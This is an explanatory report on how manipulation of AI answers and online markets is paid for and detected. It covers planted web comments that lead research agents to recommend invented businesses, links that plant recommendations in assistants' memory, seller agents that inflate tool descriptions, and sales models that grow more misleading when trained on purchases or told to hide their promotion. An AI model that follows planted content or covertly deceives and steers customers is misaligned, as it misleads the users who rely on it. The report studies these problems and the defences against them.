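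The researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agents and added about 13 words praising an invented business to the extract from one such page, so no false claim appeared on the live web. The altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented business. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned it. Reports mentioned invented roadside-assistance services much more often than invented cryptocurrencies. In a further test, one agent answered 460 questions and recommended a nonexistent dietary supplement in 10% of its answers.

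All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without publishing false claims. Commercial agents' exposure to manipulation probably varies a lot, since 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to pages written by the public, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

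A search engine can demote a spam site without losing anything useful, but a popular discussion thread may contain one planted comment among two hundred honest ones. Blocking all discussion sites stopped the attack and barely lowered an automated quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience. Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted sentences read more smoothly than the genuine comments. Much of the work therefore falls to the threads' moderators, and the study did not measure how long a planted comment survives. That survival time is *L* in the formula, and *B* is the price of a comment and an account to post it from.

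Google has also asked the sites that host such material to do more. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) describes guidance from October 2026 for services that let users publish shared pages, AI-generated content or small apps. These services should keep pages out of search by default if users mean only to share them by link, and should watch for sudden jumps in new pages or a few users who create a large share of them. A host that follows this advice stops giving spammers free use of its reputation, but it has to pay for the checking.

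### A paid network and its clients

A Chinese business already sells places in AI answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two promotional articles for a company they had invented, then looked for other accounts that posted about the same clients around the same time. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary goods and services. Only the two articles they ordered are certain to have been paid for. They inferred from posting patterns that the others were too, and a person who checked a sample of accounts agreed with 92% of those the method had flagged.

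These accounts have very few followers. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account had nine. But when nine Chinese and American AI assistants were asked buyers' questions, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, and the higher one counts any page that names the client, which will include some genuine coverage.

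In a separate set of questions, the answers mentioned the network's client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. The number of articles a client had bought in the past year had no clear relation to how often it appeared. So some clients may be paying for articles that don't help them, but the vendor still collects its fee. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers included at least one that the network promotes.

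The operators replace accounts routinely. Of the Bilibili accounts that joined in 2025, 56% published no promotions in the last sixty days of the study, and others had replaced them. The number of accounts posting promotions each month did not fall after a national television programme exposed the trade in March 2026, but the operators did change their articles. The share of Bilibili promotions with titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign, which had used 188 accounts, switched formats within days. Such operators can get around a rule against one kind of article with little more than a new template, so the researchers advise platforms to look for groups of accounts that post together.

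Google may have had more success against "best of" lists on companies' own websites. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, Ray noticed sharp falls in search visibility at several large brands in January 2026. Rijo reports her later finding that citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first fell by 38% in Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results. In 100 searches for business software, 83% of the AI answers that cited such a list did not recommend its publisher. Ray has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies that Google has penalised, and the fall does not prove that Google targeted these lists. If Google did target them, companies gain less from praising themselves on their own sites, where their interest is obvious, and have more reason to pay someone else to do it.

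Operators can also bypass web pages. A Microsoft report from February 2026, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, describes links that plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep about a user between conversations. Demoting a page doesn't remove the recommendation, which can influence answers until the user finds and deletes it.

### When sellers and buyers are both agents

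Assistants increasingly choose tools and products for people, and sellers can use agents to write the descriptions that assistants read. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market to see what happens when both sides use agents. They ran ten real data-gathering tools for Amazon on 30 products and ten for Instagram on 30 accounts, and recorded which of 12 facts each tool could return. That gave 360 questions per platform and a reliable record of which tools could answer each one.

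Each tool had a seller agent that knew what the tool returned and could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The seller's only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents then read the descriptions and chose a tool for each question. The team tested five seller models against two buyer agents on both platforms, for 20 markets in all.

In every market, tool descriptions came to promise more, including facts that the tools did not usually return. The researchers call this "toolflation". With four of the five seller models, it did little harm to buyers, whose success rate ended at most seven percentage points below where it started. It still affected sellers, as the best tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of model and platform.

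Under the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers invented abilities for their tools and copied their most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Between a quarter and two fifths of the time, buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing.

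In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the problem mild. A vendor gains nothing by adding that sentence if its rivals leave it out. The experiment probably overstates the harm in markets with repeat customers, because each buyer had no record of past failures and could not see vendors' names or usage figures. The researchers suggest that stores publish what each tool returned when it ran. Sellers would then lose customers for false descriptions, which carried no penalty in the experiment.

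### Two cases on the border

Suppose a roofing firm publishes a page for each of the forty towns where it works. Residents learn something if each page shows local jobs, prices and the name of the roofer who covers the town. If the firm instead has AI write one page and repeat it with only the town's name changed, the pages do little except rank, and they fit Google's description of scaled content abuse. Whether a page helps residents is a better test than whether the firm would publish it if search engines ignored it, because many firms write useful pages only to attract customers from search. However, someone has to read the pages to judge whether they help.

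In the second case, a good dental clinic pays an agency to include it in an article called "The five best clinics for implants". Everything in the article is true. Ray says that several companies openly sell such placements, which usually go undisclosed in the article, and that a paid link that passes ranking credit breaks Google's rules. A mention without a link may avoid that rule and still reach an AI answer. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so Tang, Wang and colleagues count an unlabelled promotion as covert advertising even if it is accurate. That seems right, because readers take the list for an independent opinion. A label would help people who read the article, but it would help people who ask an assistant only if the answer repeats it.

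Clinics can also agree to recommend each other without payment, which Search Engine Journal says is increasingly common among companies that publish lists ranking themselves first. An outsider can't distinguish this from two dentists honestly recommending each other. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation (2026)* describes a defence in which the model sorts sources by reliability before it writes an answer and discards any that resemble manipulation. This could catch crude pages, but a well-written article shows no sign that a clinic paid for it, and neither the agency nor the clinic has any reason to disclose the payment.

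## Money from clients and sales: fake reviews, paid influence and selling agents

Clients who buy favorable opinions include dental clinics that pay for a place in a list of the best clinics, Amazon sellers who pay for five-star reviews, and politicians who pay for a crowd of online supporters. They keep paying as long as the opinions bring in more than they cost. Sellers can judge this from their sales, but clients who want to change people's minds can hardly judge it at all. A company can also use its own AI agent to persuade customers instead of hiring a supplier.

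### How Amazon sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio 2021, published in *Marketing Science* in 2022) provides the best evidence on bought reviews. It studies private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A member buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also carried a commission, averaging $6.24. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

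Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked offers from these groups roughly at random and traced about 1,500 products to their Amazon pages. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, rating, price and sales rank. They knew which sellers were buying fake reviews and roughly when each seller started and stopped, whereas researchers in earlier studies had to infer which reviews were fake.

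Most of the products with bought reviews were not new or badly rated. The typical one had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier purchases of reviews may have raised it. Sales had usually been falling in the weeks before the seller began recruiting reviewers. Almost none of the products were from well-known brands, although those brands might recruit through more private channels. Of the products whose sellers the researchers found in US trademark records, 84% had sellers in China.

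### The cost of one review

The refund costs the seller less than it seems to, because Amazon passes most of the reviewer's payment on to the seller. The seller loses the product, Amazon's commission, and the sales tax and PayPal fee it covers for the reviewer. He and colleagues compare two $25 products, one of which is cheaper to make because its quality is lower.

| | Lower-quality product | Higher-quality product |
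|---|---|---|
| Making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Amazon's commission (8%) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Sales tax and PayPal fee | $2.37 | $2.37 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Buying reviews favors the worse product, because its reviews cost less and each extra sale earns more. Cheap imports often have such large markups that about one extra sale pays for a review, according to He and colleagues. Sellers would probably rarely buy bad reviews for a rival, because they would have to pay the rival's full price, and the customers they drove away might go to any of a dozen other sellers. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

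None of these costs is for writing the review. A language model could save the reviewer some time and perhaps make the occasional commission unnecessary, but somebody still has to buy the product through an account with a believable history. AI-written reviews should therefore matter more on sites that accept reviews without a purchase, where an operator needs only text and an account.

### What happened to sales

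After Amazon sellers began buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, partly because the recruited reviewers were buying the product. The products also moved up in search results. But sellers tended to cut prices and advertise more at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

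In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which helped to separate the effects. Seventy-four products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, so they gained few or no extra reviews. Sherry He and colleagues compared them with about 1,300 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon ranks products by recent sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22%, meaning that their sales fell, while the rank number of the others improved (fell) by about 16%.

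The comparison group is small, and the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, which changed what Americans were buying. The method accounts for shocks that affected all products equally, but not for those that affected, say, hair clippers more than phone cases. When the researchers repeated the test with false purge dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later, the difference disappeared, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

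Ratings and sales began falling within a week or two of the last post recruiting reviewers, and ratings ended lower than they had been in the campaign's early weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when it began.

This counts against a more charitable theory, in which fake reviews work like advertising. In that theory, a good new product can't get reviews because nobody buys a product without them. Buying the first few reviews could solve this, and the product's quality would then keep its ratings high. But the ratings of the new products in the study fell. One-star reviews measure quality imperfectly, because some buyers may have been punishing a decent product for its inflated rating, but those buyers had also been misled.

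Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing ones, so it could evidently recognise many of the fakes. But the typical recruiting campaign lasted six days, and half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, so the seller had usually collected the extra income well before Amazon acted.

### Rules against buying reviews

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid reviews on an independent shopping site, against a weight-loss supplement company that had paid for reviews on Amazon. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and allows fines for knowing violations. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating fake reviews in May 2020. Since April 2025, UK law has banned them, with fines of up to 10% of a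 company's worldwide turnover.

A fine is a serious threat to a supplement company with an American address, but much less of one to a small exporter in Shenzhen, from whom a regulator in Washington or London would struggle to collect. If the sellers in the Facebook groups are typical, most buyers of fake reviews are hard to punish with fines.

### Buying a crowd

Clients who want a message to look popular can buy fake engagement from websites in standard packages, such as 100 likes or 1,000 views. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested this market repeatedly since 2019. In its latest test, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026) put 126 non-political posts on seven social networks and ordered fake engagement from commercial providers.

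The researchers paid €252 for 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, or about a quarter of a cent each on average. Four weeks later, all of the fake engagement was still up on Bluesky, compared with 84% on Instagram, 79% on Facebook, 56% on YouTube and 43% on X.

One reason for the low price is that the same accounts serve many clients, so an operator can spread the cost of replacing an account over all of them. The researchers found that their 30,011 fake supporters had otherwise promoted mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial material. A growing amount was political, including posts against both main American parties and praise for China's armed forces. In its 2019 experiment, NATO StratCom COE judged that more than 90% of bought engagement served commercial purposes, yet up to four in five of the accounts used on Facebook had also engaged with political content.

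The businesses seem to be small. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit followed the cryptocurrency payments and estimated that one provider, apparently Russian, received about $265,000 between November 2023 and November 2025. Another, which the researchers labelled British, received about $124,000. These figures are revenue before costs, and they may miss some of the providers' income because the unit could trace only four of the ten payments from start to finish.

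Some operators offer more than volume. In an analysis in the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found accounts that join existing conversations with AI-written text and images instead of posting the same comment everywhere. An agent suits this work because it can maintain many characters at once, each with its own history and opinions, and switch between clients at no extra cost. Such accounts are harder to detect when each is only slightly active.

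### Influence or only activity

A client can easily check whether a thousand comments arrived, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. In a separate test with advertisements, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. They then ordered fake comments for the same ads. On Instagram, the providers delivered on average more than three times as many as ordered. A client who judged by the count would be pleased, but the excess is evidence only that extra comments cost the provider almost nothing.

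Fake activity might still work indirectly, because a platform may show a busy post to more people and real readers may take 17,000 comments as a sign that the subject matters. The experiment did not measure these effects, and ordinary clients rarely measure them.

Measuring a paid influence campaign's effect on opinion is expensive. Suppose a campaign raises support for a policy from 50% to 51% among the people who see it. To detect that change with the usual statistical confidence, the client would need to survey about 39,000 people who had seen the campaign and 39,000 comparable people who had not. Even at €1 per person, the survey would cost about 300 times as much as the researchers' €252 order.

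Providers who sell only activity can therefore survive alongside any who sell real influence, and they can charge less. The Chinese network that sells mentions in AI answers is in a similar position, since how often its clients appeared had no clear relation to how many articles they had bought. Some clients may not mind, such as a press officer who mainly needs a high activity count to show a minister that an announcement was popular.

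Agents that hold real conversations could give providers a more effective service to sell, since open conversations with AI models change people's opinions in trials. Providers would still have trouble proving to clients that the service works, because clients see the same dashboard of replies and likes whether or not the conversations change anyone's mind.

### Training an agent on what sells

A company that sells through its own AI agent can see which conversations end in a purchase and train the agent on them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such training makes an agent less honest. The study had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, and instructed them to stay truthful.

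A model wrote two versions of a message about each item, and another AI model played 20 customers, voters or readers who chose between them. The researchers then trained the first model on the winning versions. In the method that worked better on average, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. They used GPT-4o to look for misleading claims in messages about items not used in training. The table gives the results for the method that included predicting comments.

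| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. In one of the new pitches, the model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description gave no material. Nobody had asked the model to make up a material, but doing so could still break US law on deceptive selling.

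The changes are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% means that a trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of 50%, and the 14% amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and two of the checks flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The evidence on Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because all three checks found nearly the same large increase.

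El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's pitches from before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so what appealed to simulated customers also appealed to people. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and didn't buy anything. When the researchers replaced the simulated audience's life stories with simple facts such as age and income, training still increased populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims, but the average change in election disinformation was zero.

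OpenAI's service blocked the researchers from training one of its models on the election task, but not on the sales or social media tasks.

### Selling by instruction

Models may not need training to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers and five leading models, 61% of people picked a sponsored book after a chat. The models had only been told to promote certain titles, which the researchers chose at random, so the books had no special merit.

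The share fell to 55.5% when participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled as sponsored, but chance could explain the drop. It fell further, to 40.7%, when the model was told to hide its intentions, but only 15% of people then noticed any bias, compared with 22% when the model promoted the books openly.

The models seldom invented facts, so a rule against false statements would catch little of their bias toward sponsored books. They gave sponsored books long, warm descriptions, and gave other books brief ones with more warnings. Conversations with more warnings about the alternatives were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary the number of warnings, so the warnings may not be the cause.

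Participants could swap their book for $1, and the share who kept it was about the same whether or not the model had promoted anything. The promotion changed which book people chose, but not how much they wanted one. A shop would therefore earn more from such an agent only if some publishers paid it more than others. Real publishers might get better results than the experiment did by promoting books to the readers most likely to enjoy them. But people may choose a free e-book less carefully than something they pay for.

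Travel sites have this kind of incentive because hotels and airlines pay them different commissions. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure the result. An AI travel agent, told to maximise commission, writes a message recommending a trip. A second model plays the traveller and reads either that message or only the price, the commission rate and any extras. It rates the trip for fit, trust, risk and urgency, and a fixed formula combines these ratings with the price and budget to determine whether the traveller accepts.

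In 143 such pairs, a traveller played by a Qwen model accepted 7.7 percentage points more often after the sales message, a net difference of 11 trips. With a Llama model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points, or five trips, which was too few to rule out chance. In a larger run of 270 pairs, the difference was 3 points, which was statistically significant.

Liu selected only trips that the traveller could easily have accepted or refused, so the effect across all bookings would be smaller. The study didn't involve real travellers or a real booking site. The plain statement also disclosed the commission rate, which may account for part of the gap. Most importantly, both messages recommended the same trip, so the audit can't detect an agent that steers people by choosing which hotel to mention, which is probably the easiest way to earn a higher commission. The design is still useful,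 because comparing two messages to the same customer about the same offer separates the effect of the message from the quality of the offer.

### Whether competition alone produces manipulation

El and Zou use the phrase "Moloch's Bargain" for competitive success gained by sacrificing honesty, and they warn of a race to the bottom. On this view, a seller with a more effective pitch takes customers from the others, so every company trains its agent on whatever wins. If misleading pitches win slightly more often, the training will produce them even though nobody asked for them. Honest companies then lose customers until they do the same or close, so the pressure affects even sellers who would rather not deceive anyone.

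Training does sometimes make agents less honest, as the Qwen posts show, but it is less clear that dishonesty helps them win. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but it won almost exactly half of its contests, so the extra deception gained it nothing. Training made Llama's social media posts both more popular and more accurate. In the debates between AI models and expert humans, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Lying may help mainly because a seller can run out of true things to say about a product such as a phone case.

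The argument also requires honest companies to lose in the end, which depends on how soon customers discover the deception. El and Zou's simulated customers never received a product, so they could not be disappointed by one. Amazon's customers do receive products, and sellers who had bought reviews there lost sales once they stopped recruiting reviewers, but by then they had already made money from the weeks of higher sales. A seller who plans to drop a product after three months therefore has little reason to worry about bad reviews that arrive later.

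*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of competitive pressure more directly. AI models chose memes to post in a simulated social network, where upvotes earned them points. When models had to reach a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The threat of elimination mattered more than the size of the reward. Models under pressure chose harmful memes because they expected them to earn points, and continued after moderators had removed some of their posts. But when models competed against one another, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. The experiment shows that pressure can produce harmful behaviour even where that behaviour loses, but it cannot show which strategy would win on a real network, because the researchers set the points and the removal rate.

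Sellers can steer customers even without competition. The e-book chatbots did so in an experiment with no rival shop. A shop with no competitors has the same reason to promote whatever earns the highest commission, and its customers can't switch to another shop.

It matters more whether the seller is rewarded before or after the customer discovers the truth. Suppose an honest pitch persuades 50 of 1,000 visitors to buy a watch case, and two of them return it. An embellished pitch persuades 56, and 12 return it. Each case a customer keeps earns $10, and each return costs $15. The honest pitch makes $450 and the embellished one $260, but an agent trained on purchases alone would learn to embellish. If the company waited for the returns before training its agent, the agent would learn the honest pitch and the company would make more money.

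That correction works for a watch case because the buyer can see that it isn't silicone and return it. It works less well for a holiday, which can't be returned, or for a supplement whose buyers can't tell whether it did anything. In those markets the misleading pitch may stay more profitable however long the company measures.

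## Detection as a contest of costs

A buyer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, but she can't tell that the seller paid for the fifty reviews she read. An intermediary that sees more than one purchase, such as a marketplace, an email provider or a search engine, usually has to detect that. Operators then change whatever gave them away, which leads to an arms race in which each side's best move depends on the other's last one.

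In 1999, Google's founders published a paper on PageRank, which ranked a page by the links pointing to it. According to Google, spammers responded by paying each other for links. Before that, a link had been a fairly reliable sign that somebody found a page useful, partly because people had little reason to fake one.

Disguising a bot costs money, and an operator who can get in without it has no reason to pay. In DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026*, simple bots that made no attempt to hide accounted for 49% of a sample of harmful bot traffic.

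### What a filter takes from the operator

Detection reduces an operator's profit by letting fewer messages through or by shutting down the sending accounts sooner. In the earlier example of parcel-fee texts, each text brought in an average of 12 cents and cost six cents, including five for the phone number. The table shows how much of the six-cent profit phone carriers can eliminate.

| What the carriers do | How the operator responds | Profit per text |
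|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | No change | 6 cents |
| Halve the share of texts that arrive | No change | 0 |
| Halve the share of texts that arrive | Restores delivery with a new wording every 100 texts, at $10 each from a copywriter | −4 cents |
| Halve the share of texts that arrive | Restores delivery with a new wording every 100 texts, at a tenth of a cent each from an AI model | 6 cents |
| Halve the life of each phone number | Buys twice as many numbers | 1 cent |

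A filter that recognises each new wording after 100 texts defeats spam written by a copywriter but has little effect on spam written by a model. Shortening the life of phone numbers works against both, because a model can't generate new numbers. If each number lasts only 40 texts, the operator loses 1.5 cents per text.

Criminals can already buy a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the ones they block (Udinmwen, 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). An operator who earned $3.93 per million emails, as the Storm botnet's owners probably did selling pills, would have to send about 1.5 billion emails to recover the price. The kit therefore suits very large senders, or smaller ones whose emails are worth much more, such as those that steal company passwords.

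### Blocking the innocent and passing the abusive

A filter can err by blocking an honest person (a false positive) or by letting abuse through (a false negative). Even a very accurate filter may produce more false positives than people expect.

Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1% of them abusive, and its filter correctly classifies 99% of the abusive accounts and 99% of the honest ones.

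| | Abusive accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Passed by the filter | 100 | 980,100 |

Half of the accounts that the filter flags belong to honest people. The filter is unlikely to flag any given honest account, but honest accounts outnumber abusive ones 99 to 1. This is the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as abuse gets rarer. If only one account in 1,000 were abusive, ten of every eleven accounts flagged by the same filter would be honest.

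Email is easier in this respect. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes a Google manager as saying that 50% to 70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. If 60% were spam, more than 99% of the emails blocked by the filter in the example would be spam. It would still be a bad filter, because someone who receives 50 genuine emails a day would lose one every other day.

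Most filters produce a score, and the platform chooses how high the score must be before it acts. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 7,000 of the 10,000 abusive accounts and flags only 495 honest ones. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is now about 93%. Recall, the share of abusive accounts that the filter catches, has dropped from 99% to 70%.

If closing an honest account costs a platform *W* and leaving an abusive one open costs it *H*, the platform should close an account only when the probability that it is abusive exceeds *W* / (*W* + *H*). For example, if a wrongful closure costs $190 in lost fees and appeals, and an abusive account costs $10 in complaints, the platform should wait until it is 95% sure. But most of the harm from an abusive account falls on other people. If the platform also had to pay $500 for that harm, it should close the account once it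 is 27% sure. Herley's scammer uses the same kind of rule to decide whom to pursue.

In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (2026), Mathur, Liu and colleagues at Google chose high thresholds to protect honest creators who use AI tools. They report 95% precision for automatic action against two kinds of AI-made video channel. The system caught 83% of the rule-breaking channels that posted stories read by a synthetic voice, and 68% of those that posted AI-made sexual material. In the category for computer-generated gore, which the researchers class under child safety, 28% of automatic approvals were mistakes.

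### What each signal costs to fake

A platform can look at many things besides the text of a message, and operators find some of them much more expensive to imitate.

| Signal | What faking it costs | Honest people it may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Almost nothing | People who write formally or in a second language |
| Behaviour, such as how fast an account posts | Volume, because an account that acts like one person can do only one person's work | Heavy users and people who schedule their posts |
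| Links between accounts, such as shared devices | Separate equipment and payment details for each account | Families, agencies and owners of several channels |
| Account age | Waiting, or the price of an old account | New users |
| Verified identity | A real person's documents, and a greater risk of prosecution | People without documents, or with good reason to stay anonymous |

Spam operators who make their accounts behave like ordinary users have to pay for more accounts. An account that sends 2,000 messages a day stands out. Cutting that to 20 may avoid notice, but the operator then needs 100 times as many accounts to reach the same number of people. An AI agent makes it easier to write like a person, but the operator still needs the extra accounts.

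Restricting new accounts is a weaker barrier than it looks. Suppose a platform restricts accounts for their first 30 days and an operator loses 100 accounts a day. To replace them, he needs 3,000 more accounts aging at any time. At 29 cents each, the earlier estimate for a usable American account, these tie up only $870, and AI agents can generate plausible activity on them while they age. The delay hurts him mainly if the platform detects some of the accounts before the restriction ends.

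Identity checks cost operators the most, but they also put off honest users, so platforms tend to reserve them for people who handle money or buy reach. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Google relies on an advertiser verification programme alongside its AI models.

### Recognising text that an AI wrote

Wording used to be a better signal of spam because bulk spammers reused the same phrases and spelling mistakes. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports an estimate by the security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia and Chicago that AI writes about half of all spam. One response is to look for signs of AI writing.

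Detecting AI text works well when nobody has tried to disguise it. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of company blog posts, found that a small trained model could separate unedited AI posts from human ones almost perfectly, at almost no cost. Detection is unreliable when AI text has been reworded, and the study gives this as the reason Google's rule on mass-produced pages is based on their purpose and value.

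How well rewording helps a message evade detection depends on the method and the model used. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, rewrote 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and detectors did significantly better on some versions than on others. Switching to another AI model also changed the results, so a detector that works on one model's text may fail on another's. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scientific papers.

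The best-known false accusations come from a 2023 experiment, which *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers had an AI model improve the essays. The detectors of the time treated plain vocabulary as a sign of machine writing.

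Commercial detectors have improved since then, but it is hard to establish by how much. In tests on original academic writing from 2023 to 2025, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of texts and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the writers may have used AI, so these figures are not error rates. *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoids that difficulty by comparing 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. The edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others, although the author and the content stayed the same. The change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors.

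Platforms could not identify abuse just by getting better at detecting AI writing. *SlopShape* cites an industry estimate that about half of new English web articles are written mainly by AI. Many of those articles come from honest firms, and a fraudster can hire a person to write his lies. Evidence of AI writing can reasonably prompt a closer look at an account that has also sent 2,000 messages in a morning, but it is a poor reason on its own to close an account.

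### Judging accounts in groups

A model can give each video in a campaign a different script and picture, so comparing new videos with known spam finds no match. Google's researchers therefore stopped judging videos one at a time. Mathur and colleagues' system first looks for groups of channels that one operator probably controls, based on shared technical traces and the timing of their activity. A language model then reads a summary of each channel's videos, titles and upload pace, and judges whether the channel is mass-producing synthetic material. The system acts on clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers.

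Operators can still vary every video at almost no cost, but they now have to keep their channels from looking related, so they lose many of the savings from running them together.

Google has published several versions of the results. In one abstract, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months on a major video platform. Outlook Respawn reports that Google has not confirmed the platform is YouTube. In another abstract, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) report that the system wrongly flagged fewer than one honest channel in 2,000 in an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week. The full paper contains neither figure but reports that reviewers overturned fewer than 1% of decisions.

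These numbers are hard to reconcile. At 95% precision, 130,000 closures would include 6,500 mistakes, but an overturn rate below 1% implies fewer than 1,300 reversals. The requirement that a channel belong to a group may prevent many errors, but the groups averaged only 2.6 channels, and plenty of honest people run two or three. Some owners may also never have appealed.

The published results also omit how quickly the operators came back. If each closed channel cost 29 cents to replace, the operators' total cost was about $38,000. They would have lost far more if the channels had built up subscribers, because paying for another phone check doesn't bring subscribers back.

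In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues use the title phrase to mean the time between when a new kind of attack appears and when the platform counters it. The operator earns money throughout that gap, as a search spammer does until Google demotes his site. Their system, SAFE, tries to shorten the gap by having separate AI agents examine how a group's channels are connected, how they behave and what they post. Strong evidence of coordination might be that every channel uses the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds. The researchers report that early use has sped up investigations, but they give no figures.

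### Websites with little protection

Many websites are far behind Google at stopping bots. In June 2026 DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites. Of these sites, 65.3% stopped none of the bots and 2.4% stopped all ten. Only 5.5% stopped every basic bot, the easiest kind to recognise.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome sells bot protection and that nobody has audited its figures. The test covered only homepages, and a shop may sensibly leave its homepage open and defend its login and payment pages, where a bot can do more damage. The share of sites that stopped every bot was 8.4% two years earlier and 2.8% the year before, but the 2026 test included harder bots and more sites, so the latest drop may not mean that defences got worse.

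Digg, a site where users vote on links, reopened to the public in January 2026 and shut down two months later, after its defences against automated accounts failed. According to Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails*, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg's old web address. Automated accounts arrived within hours. Chowdhry's *Digg* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside suppliers, but Mezzell said it could no longer trust the votes and comments.

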